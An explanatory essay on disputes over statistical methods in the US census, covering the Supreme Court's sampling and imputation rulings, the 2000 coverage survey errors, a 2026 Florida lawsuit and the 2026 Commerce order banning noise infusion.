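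The plaintiffs still had to show a likely injury, and they did so through Gary Hofmeister, an Indiana resident. Ronald Weber, a professor of government, projected each state's population and undercount for 2000 and calculated how many House seats it would receive with and without the Bureau's plan. He found it a "virtual certainty" that Indiana would lose a seat under the plan. The government's experts objected that his population figures were out of date, but they did not repeat the calculation with newer ones. All nine justices accepted that Hofmeister could sue, because voters in a state with one fewer representative have less influence in Congress.

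Indiana lost a House seat after the 2000 census even though the Bureau used no sampling for apportionment. A law that lets people challenge a method before anyone uses it saves years, but courts must then rely on forecasts of whom the method would harm.

### The 1999 ruling

The Court ruled by five votes to four that the Census Act barred both uses of sampling for apportionment. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the majority, accepted that the wording of section 195 alone could be read either way, so she relied on its history. For over 200 years, she wrote, census laws had prohibited sampling in apportionment, and Congress would not have ended that tradition through a small change of phrasing. The narrower exception in section 195 therefore overrode the general permission in section 141. On her reading, the 1976 amendment still had a purpose because it made sampling for other census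 data mandatory rather than optional.

In a part of the opinion that only two other justices joined, O'Connor added that no member of Congress had mentioned such a change in the 1976 debates, even though it would probably have moved House seats between states. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but did not join that part. He objected to interpreting a law by what individual legislators had said about it, and even more to relying on what they had not said.

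The appeal to 200 years of history is weaker than it sounds. Early Congresses required census takers to visit every home, but they could not have meant to reject modern survey sampling, which the Bureau began using only in the 1940s. Scalia made the argument better by pointing out that Congress had never allowed estimates to stand in for people census takers could not reach, even though Americans of the time knew how to estimate a population. Thomas Jefferson had estimated Virginia's in 1782, apparently to within one or two percent.

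Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the main dissent. He pointed out that section 141 permits sampling in the census that decides apportionment, without setting limits on it, and that section 195 only specifies when the Secretary must use it. If the majority was right, he argued, the words Congress added to section 141 in 1976 had changed nothing. According to a Senate report, those words were meant "to encourage the use of sampling and surveys" in the ten-year census. He thought the most likely explanation for the silence in the debates was that nobody in 1976 objected to an improvement that would also save money.

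Consistent with this reading, Waxman and colleagues had argued that section 195 was never a ban, even in 1957. It was a permission with an exception, and the ban on sampling for apportionment came from other parts of the Act, such as the duty to visit every home, which Congress had since repealed. They compared it to a radio announcement on a snowy morning that all federal employees except senior ones may stay at home. That announcement does not require a senior employee who has already arranged a day off to go to work. This is a serious answer to O'Connor, whose argument depended on Congress having "explicitly prohibited" sampling for apportionment in 1957. But accepting it means believing that Congress carefully preserved the exception in 1976 while intending it to have almost no effect on what the Secretary could do.

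Justice Stephen Breyer took a middle position. He thought section 195 prohibited sampling only as a substitute for a headcount, and that the coverage survey was a supplement to one. He would also have allowed the sampled follow-up because it affected only the last 10 percent of homes in each tract, though he said this might be near the limit of the Secretary's discretion. O'Connor replied that the Act refers to the "determination" of the population, and that under the plan nobody would have determined the population until both sampling steps were complete. Her rule is easier to apply, since under Breyer's the next secretary to propose estimating 15 percent of homes would have faced a lawsuit over whether that was too many.

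The majority did not decide whether the Constitution's phrase "actual Enumeration" also rules out sampling. Scalia thought it might. Dictionaries of the period define enumeration as counting one by one, and he argued that this doubt was a reason to read the statute as a ban. The Office of Legal Counsel had used the same principle five years earlier to reach the opposite conclusion. Stevens thought that "actual" only distinguished a real census from the guesses the framers used to allocate seats in the first House, and that the Constitution leaves the manner of counting to Congress. After the 1999 ruling, Congress could repeal the statutory ban but could not be sure that a sampled census would survive a constitutional challenge. The Court returned to the phrase in 2002 in *Utah v. Evans*, a dispute over a different statistical technique.

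### The 2000 coverage survey

The ruling applied only to apportionment. The majority said the Act required sampling for other census data where feasible. The Census Bureau therefore went back to visiting every home that did not reply, and used the resulting count to apportion House seats. It also surveyed about 300,000 housing units to measure coverage, and hoped to use the results to correct the figures for drawing electoral districts and distributing federal money. In June 2000 the Bureau published a preliminary finding that the corrected data would be more accurate.

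Both parties tried to settle in advance who would decide whether to adjust the census figures. In October 2000 the Clinton administration gave the decision to the Bureau's director, who would take advice from a committee of senior career officials. If the committee recommended adjustment and the director refused, the Bureau would still have to publish the adjusted figures. Meanwhile Alaska, Arizona, Colorado, Kansas and Virginia passed laws requiring unadjusted data for their redistricting, and no state required adjusted data. In February 2001 the new Republican Secretary of Commerce, Donald Evans, took the decision back. Los Angeles and other cities sued within days, assuming that the committee would recommend adjustment and Evans would overrule it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Census 2000* (2001), the committee instead recommended on 1 March against using the adjusted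 data for redistricting, and Evans announced on 6 March that he would follow its advice.

The committee could not explain a discrepancy between two population estimates. The survey indicated that the census had missed a net total of about 3.3 million people, or 1.2 percent of the population, while demographic analysis put the population about 1.8 million below the census count. The law required the Bureau to send the states their redistricting data before 1 April, and the committee needed longer than that to find out which estimate was wrong.

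By October 2001 the Bureau's staff had found that the census had counted millions of people twice and that the survey had missed many of these duplicates. The survey checked for errors mainly in and around the blocks it had sampled, so a student counted both at college and at a parent's home in another state could be recorded as two correctly counted people. Dual-system estimation multiplies the number of people the census counted correctly, so if that number is 1 percent too high, the population estimate will be too. The Bureau concluded that the survey had overstated the net undercount by at least 3 million people, and decided not to use the adjusted figures for federal funding either.

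In March 2003 the Bureau published a revised estimate that the 2000 census had produced a net overcount of about 1.3 million people, or 0.5 percent. The new population estimate was about 4.6 million lower than the survey's first one, a difference larger than the undercount the survey had originally reported.

The revision supported the survey's finding that the census had counted some groups better than others, although the survey had been badly wrong about the total. The Bureau estimated a net undercount of 1.8 percent for Black residents and a net overcount of 1.1 percent for non-Hispanic white residents. The gap of nearly three percentage points was about twice as large as in the first results.

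### Whether the ban prevented an error or blocked a better method

It probably did both, because the plan's two uses of sampling had different weaknesses.

The case that the ban prevented an error rests on the coverage survey. State totals for apportionment were due by the end of December 2000, but the Bureau did not understand the problem with duplicates until autumn 2001. Under the original plan, it would almost certainly have built the error into the official population. The planned survey was more than twice the size of the one the Bureau carried out, but a larger sample would not have helped the Bureau find a person's second record in a distant state. The error might have been spread evenly enough across the states to leave the apportionment of seats unchanged. Its size is also uncertain, because the census that the Court stopped would have involved fewer home visits and might have produced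 a different number of duplicates.

But the ban did not apply to redistricting or federal funding, and the Bureau avoided the error there too. It had a complete headcount to fall back on and an independent estimate to check the survey against, and its officials were free to reject their own work. Of these, only the headcount resulted from the Court's ruling. A law requiring the Bureau to use the survey would have forced it to make the mistake, as such a law would have in 1990. The Bureau's plan to produce a single figure could have had much the same effect without any law, which suggests that the ban corrected a weakness in that plan as well as restricting the choice of method.

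Of the methods the ban blocked, the sampled follow-up is the most likely to have been an improvement. The coverage survey's failure is weak evidence about the follow-up, which was meant to save visits, because the survey's main fault was that it missed duplicates. Estimating a tenth of the homes in a tract from a random sample of similar homes nearby is a fairly modest use of statistics. But the Bureau had never tried this in a full census, so the promised savings and accuracy remain forecasts.

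Section 195 bars the use of sampling to apportion House seats, however accurate sampling turns out to be. It has no provision for lifting the ban if the Bureau shows that sampling is as accurate as the methods the law allows. The Bureau could improve its surveys for decades and still need an act of Congress to use them for apportionment, and members would be voting on a method that might take seats from their own states.

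The best argument for the ban, which Scalia made in a passage that three other justices joined, accepts that a headcount may be less accurate. Stevens had argued that the Constitution aims at equal representation and that the most accurate method serves this best. Scalia answered that this argument worked only if every estimate were better than a headcount, or if Congress could be trusted to allow only those that were, and he thought both plainly false. The party that controlled Congress could pick the technique that gave it more seats from among those with some expert support. Judges would then have to decide which estimates were too distorted to accept, without a headcount to compare them with. A headcount might therefore be the most accurate method "with minimal possibility of partisan manipulation".

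The coverage surveys support him more strongly than he could have known in 1999. The Bureau produced twelve sets of estimates for 1980, cut its estimate of the 1990 undercount by more than a million people after finding mistakes, and revised its estimate for 2000 from an undercount to an overcount. There is no sign that anyone made these changes for political reasons. But if statisticians acting in good faith can change the total by millions, a dishonest official could change it by a small amount, and in 2020 a House seat depended on 89 people. A headcount involves fewer technical choices that could disguise such a change.

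It does not remove those choices altogether. Officials still decide how many times to visit a home, where to advertise and in which languages, and Congress decides how much to spend. A headcount also tends to miss the same groups every time, so its errors are not politically neutral. A party that benefits from those errors can protect its advantage just by insisting on the traditional method. Breyer made the related point that an unadjusted headcount has its own biases.

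Another way to prevent manipulation would be to fix every detail of a sampling method before anyone has seen the data. The Bureau partly did this by publishing its plan in 1997. A strict commitment would have stopped officials from adjusting the method to favour a party, but it would also have stopped them from rejecting the survey in March 2001. Any rule that lets officials correct mistakes also leaves them some room to manipulate the results.

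Giving up some accuracy to keep partisans from influencing the method makes most sense for apportionment, because one state's gain is another's loss and the result stands for ten years. The argument is much weaker for federal grants, which agencies can recalculate when better figures arrive. Section 195, as the Court read it, roughly matches this distinction by forbidding sampling for apportionment and requiring it, where feasible, for everything else.

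## Imputation and the dispute over what the sampling ban covers

The 1999 ruling stopped the Census Bureau from using sampling to apportion House seats, but it did not settle which other kinds of statistical inference the ban covered. In 2000 the Bureau tried to reach every home that had not replied, but it still had no usable answer for some addresses. It filled those gaps by imputation, and as a result North Carolina received a House seat that would otherwise have gone to Utah. Utah sued, arguing that imputation was a kind of sampling.

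### How the Bureau fills in an address that never answers

Suppose the residents of apartment 4B never return their census form. Census takers try up to six times to reach them by phone or in person. They also ask a neighbour, who says somebody lives there but doesn't know how many people. When time runs out, the Bureau looks for a "donor", the nearest apartment whose residents also didn't mail back a form but were counted by a census taker. If three people live in the donor apartment, the Bureau records three people in 4B.

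This is hot-deck imputation. "Hot" means that the donor's data come from the current census, whereas a "cold deck" would use an earlier one. The opinions in *Utah v. Evans* (2002) describe three versions. The Bureau used household-size imputation for homes like 4B, which it knew were occupied but for which it lacked the number of residents. It used occupancy imputation when it knew that a home existed but not whether anyone lived there. It used status imputation when it did not know whether an address was a home at all, for example because the records conflicted over whether the site held a house or an empty lot. When follow-up ended in 2000, the Bureau could not classify about 0.4 percent of addresses as occupied, vacant or nonexistent. It also lacked the household size for about 0.2 percent of the addresses it had classified as occupied.

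If the Bureau had left these addresses blank, it would in effect have counted them as empty, because a state's population is the sum of the numbers at its addresses. It would have counted nobody at 4B, although the neighbour said that somebody lives there. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Opinion & Order* (2026) quotes the Bureau's explanation that a blank would be "like assigning a count of 0" and less accurate overall than imputing a number. Zero is always too low for an occupied home, while a donor's number can be too high or too low, so some of the errors cancel out over many homes. The argument is weaker for status imputation, because some of those addresses have no residents.

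### How the majority separated imputation from sampling

Imputation added 1,172,144 people to the 2000 census, or about 0.4 percent of the population. It raised North Carolina's population by 0.4 percent but Utah's by only 0.2 percent. Both sides agreed that Utah would have kept the seat if the Bureau had counted no one at the unresolved addresses.

The Supreme Court ruled for the Bureau in June 2002. Justice Stephen Breyer, who in 1999 had wanted to read the sampling ban narrowly, wrote for five justices. He borrowed an example from the government's lawyers. In it, a librarian who counts the books on every tenth shelf and multiplies by ten has used sampling. Another librarian counts every book, finds some gaps where borrowed books belong, and estimates from the width of nearby books how many would fill them. She has made an inference, but most people would still say she counted the books.

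Breyer drew three tests from the example. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who had written the 1999 ruling, rejected all of them in a partial dissent.

| Test | Sampling | Imputation | O'Connor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature of the enterprise | Plans from the start to collect data from only part of the population | Tries to count everyone and processes the gaps afterwards | Statisticians also sample from data they have already collected |
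| Method | Selects a part at random so that it resembles the whole | Selects one home, not at random, to resemble another | Textbooks recognise nonrandom sampling too |
| Immediate objective | Extrapolates from the part to the whole population | Supplies a missing fact about one address | The Bureau could escape the ban by describing its aim differently |

The majority relied partly on the wording of section 195, which refers to "the statistical method known as 'sampling'". Breyer took "known as" and the quotation marks as signs of a technical term, and he cited a 1965 textbook by Leslie Kish, according to which statisticians generally use "sampling" to mean random sampling. He also argued that the Commerce Department, which had asked for the law in 1957, accepted its restriction on sampling for apportionment. The Bureau was already using imputation and meant to continue, so it would probably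 have objected if it had thought the restriction covered imputation too. The two methods also had different purposes, since sampling was meant to save money, while imputation costs a little extra after the visits have failed.

Utah's definition of sampling was too broad to be workable. It covered any use of information about part of a population to infer something about the whole, which Breyer said came close to describing inference itself. He suggested that it might even stop the Bureau from using statistics to decide whether a neighbour or a postal worker is the better person to ask about a house where no one has responded.

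### The partial dissents

O'Connor offered a narrower definition that avoids this problem. She proposed that sampling means surveying a selected subset directly on some attribute and then using that subset to estimate the same attribute in the population. This definition would exclude asking which informants are most reliable, but it would include hot-deck imputation, because the Bureau selected a group of donor homes, already knew how many people lived in them, and used those numbers to estimate how many people it had failed to count.

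In a 1997 document, the Bureau told Congress that most people would call it sampling whenever someone draws conclusions about a whole population from data on part of it, but that professional statisticians use "sample" only for selections made by the methods of their science. Both sides could quote this document in support, since O'Connor relied on the everyday meaning and Breyer on the professional one.

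O'Connor also found the majority's reading odd because, if only random selection counts as sampling, Congress banned the most accurate kind of sampling and allowed the less accurate kinds. She thought the small scale of imputation did not exempt it from the ban, because the 1999 ruling had applied the ban to sampling that merely supplemented a headcount.

O'Connor also raised the risk of manipulation. Breyer thought manipulation would be difficult because nobody knows in advance which states imputation will favour, and he saw no reason why filling gaps with zeros would be safer. O'Connor replied that the majority had not required the Bureau to impute. An official could therefore wait for the results before deciding whether to use them, as the Secretary of Commerce had done with the adjusted figures in 1991. Breyer answered only that the Court could deal with such a case if it arose. A rule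 that chose either imputation or zeros before the census would have met her objection.

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissented on constitutional grounds. He argued that the framers knew people could estimate populations and deliberately required an "actual Enumeration" instead. He noted that the Bureau's own documents described hot-deck imputation as "estimation". Status imputation troubled him most, because the Commerce Department had described it as covering households "for which we know nothing", and some of them might not exist.

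Breyer answered that the estimates the framers had in mind were rough ones, such as those based on the number of taxpayers or militiamen. Since 1800, census takers had also accepted the word of neighbours and landlords about people they could not find, and he thought relying on such hearsay took at least as much inference as copying a number from the house next door. The comparison is fair for 4B, where a neighbour has confirmed that somebody lives at the address, but not where nobody has told the Bureau anything.

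The majority upheld imputation under the Constitution only in the circumstances of 2000. The Bureau had made every effort to reach each household, and had used inference, not sampling, for a tiny percentage of the population. The alternative was far less accurate, and manipulation was therefore highly unlikely. Breyer declined to say how far the Bureau could go beyond that.

### Whether the distinction is statistical or legal

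The two techniques can be compared using a tract of 1,000 homes, of which 670 return their forms. Under the sampling plan that the Court blocked in 1999, census takers would have visited 230 of the remaining 330 homes and used the results to estimate the other 100. Under the 2000 census procedure, they would have tried to visit all 330 and, at the national rate, been unable to classify about four. In both cases the Bureau would use much the same calculation to infer who lived in the unresolved homes, based on nearby homes that had also failed to mail back a form.

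The two cases differ statistically in why the homes are missing. Under the sampling plan, the Bureau would have chosen the 100 unvisited homes at random, so they would have differed from the visited ones only by chance, and statisticians could have calculated a margin of error. The four homes in the 2000 census were missing because census takers could not get an answer. Their residents might have worked nights or avoided officials, or the homes might have been empty. Statisticians cannot tell from the census returns alone whether such homes resemble the neighbouring homes where someone did answer.

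Breyer's distinction has a statistical basis, but it does not make imputation the sounder inference. It forbids sampling, whose error can be calculated, and allows imputation, which depends on an assumption about people nobody could reach. Imputation was acceptable in 2000 mainly because it affected so few homes, but section 195 has no exception for small amounts. The expert evidence was also less one-sided than it appears in the opinion. Utah's experts testified at trial that imputation was sampling, but the state did not rely on them in the Supreme Court.

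The line between sampling and imputation is therefore mostly a legal one, drawn from the wording of the statute and the Bureau's past practice. But it also protects the effort to reach people, which many supporters of a headcount care about. The two methods end in similar inferences, but a sampling plan lets the Bureau decide in advance not to visit certain homes, while last-resort imputation requires it to try every home first.

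### The challenge to the 2020 census

The pandemic made that effort harder for the Bureau, and the 2020 census prompted a new lawsuit. Two Republican groups in Florida and their presidents sued in September 2025, represented by America First Legal, which News From The States describes as a conservative organisation co-founded by Stephen Miller, the White House deputy chief of staff. Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman from Florida, joined in November. According to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*, the early complaints challenged imputation for "group quarters", such as student dormitories and nursing homes, and the random noise that the Bureau adds to published figures to protect privacy.

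A panel of three federal judges dismissed the case on 3 February 2026 because the plaintiffs had sued too late. Two weeks later, the plaintiffs filed a new complaint that challenged the "statistical methods" of the 2020 census more broadly. They argued that the Bureau had violated the Constitution's requirement of an "actual Enumeration" and exceeded the Secretary's authority under section 141 of the Census Act. They did not rely on section 195, which the Supreme Court had already held does not cover imputation.

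Their main figure was 10.9 million "whole-person imputations", equal to 3.4 percent of the 2020 count. That seems far above the tiny percentage the Court approved in 2002. In the *Jurisdictional Statement* (2026) for its appeal, America First Legal also says the Bureau had not exhausted its efforts to reach people. It describes late mailings, postponed fieldwork and an instruction to census takers not to knock on doors. If these claims are right, at least two of the circumstances Breyer listed were missing in 2020.

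But the 10.9 million is not comparable with the 1.2 million people imputed in 2000. America First Legal itself calls the 2020 figure nearly double the one for 2000, which implies that the equivalent figure for 2000 was above 5 million. The 10.9 million covers every person for whom the Bureau had to impute all characteristics, such as age and race. A neighbour may know that three people live next door but nothing else about them, so the figure probably includes many people in households whose size someone had told the Bureau. The number of people whose existence the Bureau had to guess was presumably much smaller.

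The harm to Florida is also hard to trace to imputation. The Bureau's follow-up survey estimated that the census undercounted the state by 3.48 percent, or about 760,000 people, and America First Legal says Florida missed another House seat by 171,561. But those people were still missing after imputation had added others to the count, so Florida's total would have been even smaller without it. The state could have gained from removing imputed people only if other states lost more, and the Bureau reported that whole-person imputation had "very little impact on net coverage error estimates".

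The plaintiffs said the census had omitted 18.8 million people, and they instead wanted the court to order the Bureau to account for them by contacting them directly. That could in principle help Florida, but census takers would have to establish where millions of people were living in April 2020. The evidence for the undercount comes from a sample survey, so the plaintiffs were challenging the apportionment with the kind of estimate that section 195 keeps out of it.

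On 7 July 2026 the panel dismissed the new complaint with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot file another version. The judges held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to sue over an injury of their own that a court can remedy. They also held again that the suit was too late. The four-year time limit began in April 2021, when the Bureau published its state totals, or at the latest on 12 August 2021, when it released its redistricting data. The plaintiffs sued on 15 September 2025, about a month after the later deadline. The panel did not decide whether the Bureau's use of imputation in 2020 was lawful.

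Judge Steven Merryday dissented and called the outcome "a legal and temporal trap". The Bureau did not publish its estimate of Florida's undercount until 2022. America First Legal argues that a claim is not ripe until such evidence appears, and that by then states have already held elections under the disputed figures. This argument is not very persuasive on the time limit, since the plaintiffs had about three years to sue after the estimate came out. It is stronger on the remedy. In 2002 the Supreme Court allowed Utah to sue after the census partly because several months remained before the first election under the new apportionment. The undercount estimates for the 2020 census came out in the same year as the first election under that census's apportionment.

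The plaintiffs appealed to the Supreme Court in *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* (2026), No. 26-205. The docket shows that the government and a group of intervenors each filed a motion to affirm on 14 October, asking the justices to uphold the dismissal without a full hearing. The Trump administration was thus opposing an organisation co-founded by one of its own senior officials. The Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm* raises only standing and timeliness, though it notes in passing that *Utah v. Evans* approved limited imputation after the Bureau has exhausted its efforts to reach people. The appeal is confined to the same two issues, so even if the challengers won, the case would probably just go back to the lower court.

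The justices were due to consider the appeal at their private conference on 13 November. The Supreme Court's *Orders of the Court* (2026) page shows that they issued a regular list of orders three days later, but the case's docket still showed no decision as of late November.

### What naming a method does to litigation

Section 195 doesn't define sampling, so the question in 2002 was whether imputation counted as sampling. A House seat depended on the answer, but neither side had to prove which state deserved it, and the dispute hardly touched on whether imputation made the apportionment fairer. Breyer observed that Utah was challenging the nature of the method, not its accuracy. O'Connor noted that nobody had cited a study showing that imputation improved the figures for each state's share of the population, and that the Bureau admitted it had designed the process around the accuracy of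 the total.

Broader wording would have made clear whether the ban covered imputation, but it would have created a different problem. The bill that President Clinton vetoed in 1997 would have barred sampling "or any other statistical procedure" for apportionment, which would very likely have covered imputation and left the Bureau to record zeros. Later that year Congress wrote a broad definition into section 209, the provision that lets people sue over census methods. It covers any statistical procedure that adds or subtracts people "as a result of statistical inference". But section 209 only lets people challenge methods that some other law forbids. Its definition therefore affects who can go to court, while the scope of the ban still depends on the undefined word "sampling" in section 195.

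The dispute over what the ban covers has so far done little damage to the census. The Bureau won in 2002, less than 18 months after the new apportionment took effect, and the lower court has dismissed the Florida case twice. According to America First Legal, the Bureau plans to use count imputation again in 2030. A law that set only a standard would not have prevented all of this litigation either. The Florida plaintiffs rely on the constitutional phrase "actual Enumeration", which names no technique, and judges have also disagreed about what it means.

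The Bureau had used imputation for decades, Congress knew about it and had not objected, and Breyer treated that history as evidence of what the ban meant. A new technique would lack that support, so a court would have to decide whether it more closely resembled the banned methods or the permitted ones. If a law barred AI developers from relying on multiple-choice tests, for instance, a court might have to decide whether the ban covered a new test in which the model writes a free answer and a program matches it to one of four options. The court could decide that without learning whether the test measures dangerous ability well.

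## The 2026 order banning statistical noise in census data

Congress wrote the ban on sampling into a statute, so only Congress can lift it. On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Department banned another statistical technique, noise infusion, through an internal order that took effect the same day. Noise infusion adds random amounts to published statistics so that readers cannot identify anyone from them. The order changes what the Census Bureau may publish but does not affect how it counts people.

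### What noise does to a count

Federal law requires the Bureau to keep individual answers confidential, and leaving out names is not enough to do that. CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) gives the example of a census tract with only one Asian woman over 75, whose neighbours could learn from a detailed table whether she is poor. Readers can also combine tables. If one table gives the average age of a block's two residents as 40 and another shows that the older one is 45, the younger must be 35.

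The table below shows what the Bureau might publish for a block with 23 residents. The noise has a standard deviation of 3, so the published figure will usually be within 6 of the true one.

| Method | Published figure | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 23 | The population is 23 |
| Noise infusion | 26, or another number near 23 | It is probably between 20 and 32 |
| Coarsening, here by rounding to the nearest ten | 20 | It is between 15 and 24 |
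| Suppression | None | Nothing, unless other figures give it away |

Suppressing one figure tends to require suppressing others. If the Bureau withholds one block's figure but publishes the other blocks' figures and the total for all the blocks, readers can find the missing number by subtraction, so the Bureau has to withhold a second figure too.

For a single block, rounding is about as inaccurate as this noise, because a typical rounding error is also about 3. The two differ when blocks are added together. If each of n blocks has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, some of the errors cancel out and the total has a standard deviation of σ√n, while the population grows in proportion to n. A hundred blocks of 23 people have 2,300 residents and a typical error of 30, so the error falls from 13 percent of the population to 1.3 percent. With 10,000 blocks, it is 0.13 percent.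 Rounding each block to 20 would leave the total 13 percent too low, no matter how many blocks there were.

Real blocks vary in size, so many rounding errors would cancel too. But small counts, such as three toddlers on a block, would nearly all round down to zero. The Bureau can avoid this problem for towns and counties by publishing a separate rounded total for each, but not for an area nobody has defined yet, such as an electoral district that a mapmaker will assemble from blocks.

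Differential privacy defines mathematically how much noise is enough. Adding or removing one person's record may not make any result more than e^ε times as likely, where ε is a number the Bureau chooses. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. For the most common kind of noise, a standard deviation of 3 corresponds to an ε of just under 0.5. Any published figure is then at most about 1.6 times as likely with the person's record as without it, so it is weak evidence of whether that person lived in the area. The ε values of separate releases add up, so the Bureau can keep a running total of the risk.

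### Which 2020 figures contained noise

The Bureau protected the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses by swapping some households' records with those of similar or nearby households, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026). For 2020 it adopted differential privacy, which adds statistical noise to the data. It left the state population totals exact, so noise had no effect on apportionment, although the Florida plaintiffs who sued over the 2020 census at first complained about it. It added noise to the populations of smaller areas, down to the block, and to the demographic figures that states use to draw electoral districts.

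Early tests led many data users to fear the districting figures would be useless. Republican officials in Alabama sued to block the new system but later dropped the case, and mapmakers across the country used the noisy figures, according to the NPR story *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, carried by Michigan Public.

The Bureau intended to do much the same in 2030. In 2025 a working group of its staff compared ten methods, including suppression, rounding and three kinds of swapping, against seven principles such as transparency and the ability to measure disclosure risk. The group agreed to protect block populations with formally private noise, the family of methods that includes differential privacy. A policy committee adopted that choice and again decided to publish exact state totals. The Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program*,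 which describes this work, now carries a notice that the order has made it out of date.

### What the order requires

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), also called Department Administrative Order 216-26, applies to the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces the national economic accounts. Its stated main aim is to give the public "accurate and objective information". It also commits the department to balancing accuracy with confidentiality, objectivity and relevance.

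The order ranks the methods for protecting privacy. Agencies must prefer coarsening, which means rounding figures, grouping them or giving ranges. They may suppress a figure only as a last resort, when a law prohibits coarsening or when coarsening would substantially defeat the accuracy or usability of the product. They may not use noise infusion for any statistical product. Statutes override the order where the two conflict, so the duty of confidentiality still applies. If rounding and grouping cannot protect people in a small county, the Bureau must withhold the figures.

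The department did not invite public comment. Administrative orders are internal directives, so the notice-and-comment procedure for agency rules does not apply to them. The Bureau's leaders gave the fullest public explanation two months later, when they took questions at a statisticians' conference in Boston.

The order defines noise infusion as modifying a dataset by adding random values to certain entries, but it names no techniques, so the Bureau had to work out what the ban covered. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that the Bureau reads the ban to include swapping and most uses of synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate real ones. Probabilistic rounding, in which a count of 23 has a 70 percent chance of becoming 20 and a 30 percent chance of becoming 30, remains legal.

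This line is oddly drawn, because probabilistic rounding changes a published figure by a random amount, while swapping only moves real records from place to place. Jarosz and colleagues describe the permitted techniques as ones that leave the underlying records intact, but the 2020 system also left them intact, since it added noise to counts calculated from the confidential records. According to *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026), the Bureau has also ruled out probabilistic rounding for the 2030 census and requires special approval for it elsewhere. As with imputation and sampling, the dispute is over what a banned word means, but here the agency settled it in eight weeks without a court.

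### The delayed survey and other effects

The order first visibly disrupted the American Community Survey, the Bureau's yearly survey of subjects such as income, education, commuting and health insurance. On 4 August the U.S. Census Bureau (2026) announced that it could not yet give a release date for the 2025 one-year estimates, because it was still looking for a way to comply. In a letter organised by The Census Project (2026), more than 100 groups, including the National Association of Home Builders and the American Academy of Pediatrics, urged the Commerce Secretary to resolve the problem.

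The estimates came out on 29 October, at least six weeks later than in each of the previous three years. CTData, a data organisation in Connecticut, checked a sample of tables with small numbers and found no conclusive evidence that the Bureau had published less than in 2021 to 2024. So the worst predictions have not come true for this release. But this release was the easiest case, because most one-year tables cover only areas with at least 65,000 residents, where one person is hard to pick out.

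The five-year estimates, which combine five years of answers to cover much smaller places, will be a harder test. On 4 December the Bureau announced that it was working to publish them in January 2027 (Newsroom America, *Census Bureau Targets January 2027 for 2021-2025 ACS 5-Year Estimates*, 2026). They will contain four years of data protected by the old methods and one year protected by the new ones. The first five-year file with no noise will be the one for 2029, so small towns may not see the full effect until that file is published.

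Other products will probably lose more. In the Bureau's simulation, the permitted methods would let it release only 10 percent of the data it now publishes in the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, a set of local employment statistics. For now it can keep publishing the indicators with noise, because about a dozen states supply the underlying records under agreements that require it. The Bureau is still looking for an alternative to noise for its county-level business statistics.

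The largest uncertainty is how the order will affect the 2030 census. The last districting file that the Bureau published without any such protection came from the 1980 census. It had less detail on race, no figures for people of voting age, and block-level data for only some areas. John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, who led the adoption of differential privacy, told NPR that most mapmakers would probably find coarsened data unusable. The order may also make it harder to measure how well the census worked, since analysts need detailed county figures by age to estimate the undercount of young children.

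According to Jarosz and colleagues, leaked planning documents cite the order as a reason to stop asking about race and ethnicity in 2030. In that case, a rule about how to protect answers would determine which questions the government asks.

### The dispute over accuracy and authority

The Commerce Department argues that noise makes official statistics less accurate and the public less willing to trust them. Kristen Eichamer, a department spokesperson, told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the department's products. She did not respond when NPR asked for examples. George Cook, the Bureau's acting director, said the aim was to publish "more or less what it's collected". The Bureau's leaders also argued that noise is hard to explain, whereas users can see when a figure has been rounded or withheld and can allow for it.

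The point about visibility has some merit. A reader can tell that a figure of 20 is rounded, but a noisy 26 looks exact. But this is a stronger argument against swapping, because the Bureau kept the swapping rate secret. With differential privacy, the Bureau can publish the amount of noise, and users can calculate a margin of error from it.

The claim about accuracy is weaker. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026) argues that modern methods are in many cases more accurate than rounding, as the example of the hundred blocks suggests. It adds that some critics of the noise in the 2020 census are also worried about the order. In Kansas, 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 residents, and the Bureau may struggle to publish any detailed figures for them.

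In the Population Association of America's *Statement on Commerce's Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products*, five statistical and population research organisations predicted that the order would lead to less privacy, less usable data, or both. They asked the Commerce Department to withdraw it or at least publish an implementation plan for comment. The American Statistical Association told its members in *New Department of Commerce order on disclosure avoidance* that the order "handcuffs" the agencies. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families warns that people who doubt the Bureau can protect their answers may stop responding, which would worsen the undercount.

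Hart's analysis is more neutral. The Data Foundation, which he heads, takes no position on whether the order should stand. He reports the Bureau's assurance that it will not discontinue any product because of the order. He treats how much accuracy to give up for privacy as a policy decision for officials who answer to the public, and how to carry out that choice as a statistical decision for the agency's technical staff. He also faults the Bureau because its staff had long presented the choice of ε as technical when it was a decision about how much risk to accept.

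He is right about ε, and that gives elected officials a legitimate reason to intervene. But by his own distinction the order goes too far, as several statisticians at the Boston meeting pointed out, because it fixes the method as well as the priority. The department could instead have set a standard, for instance by requiring 95 percent of published block populations to be within five of the confidential count and limiting disclosure risk. Staff could then have used noise, coarsening or a mixture, or reported that no method could meet both requirements. Under the order, they may not use noise even where they can show that it is more accurate and safer. Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has asked whether the department had enough technical evidence for the change and whether it adequately consulted experts.

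### Two proposals in Congress

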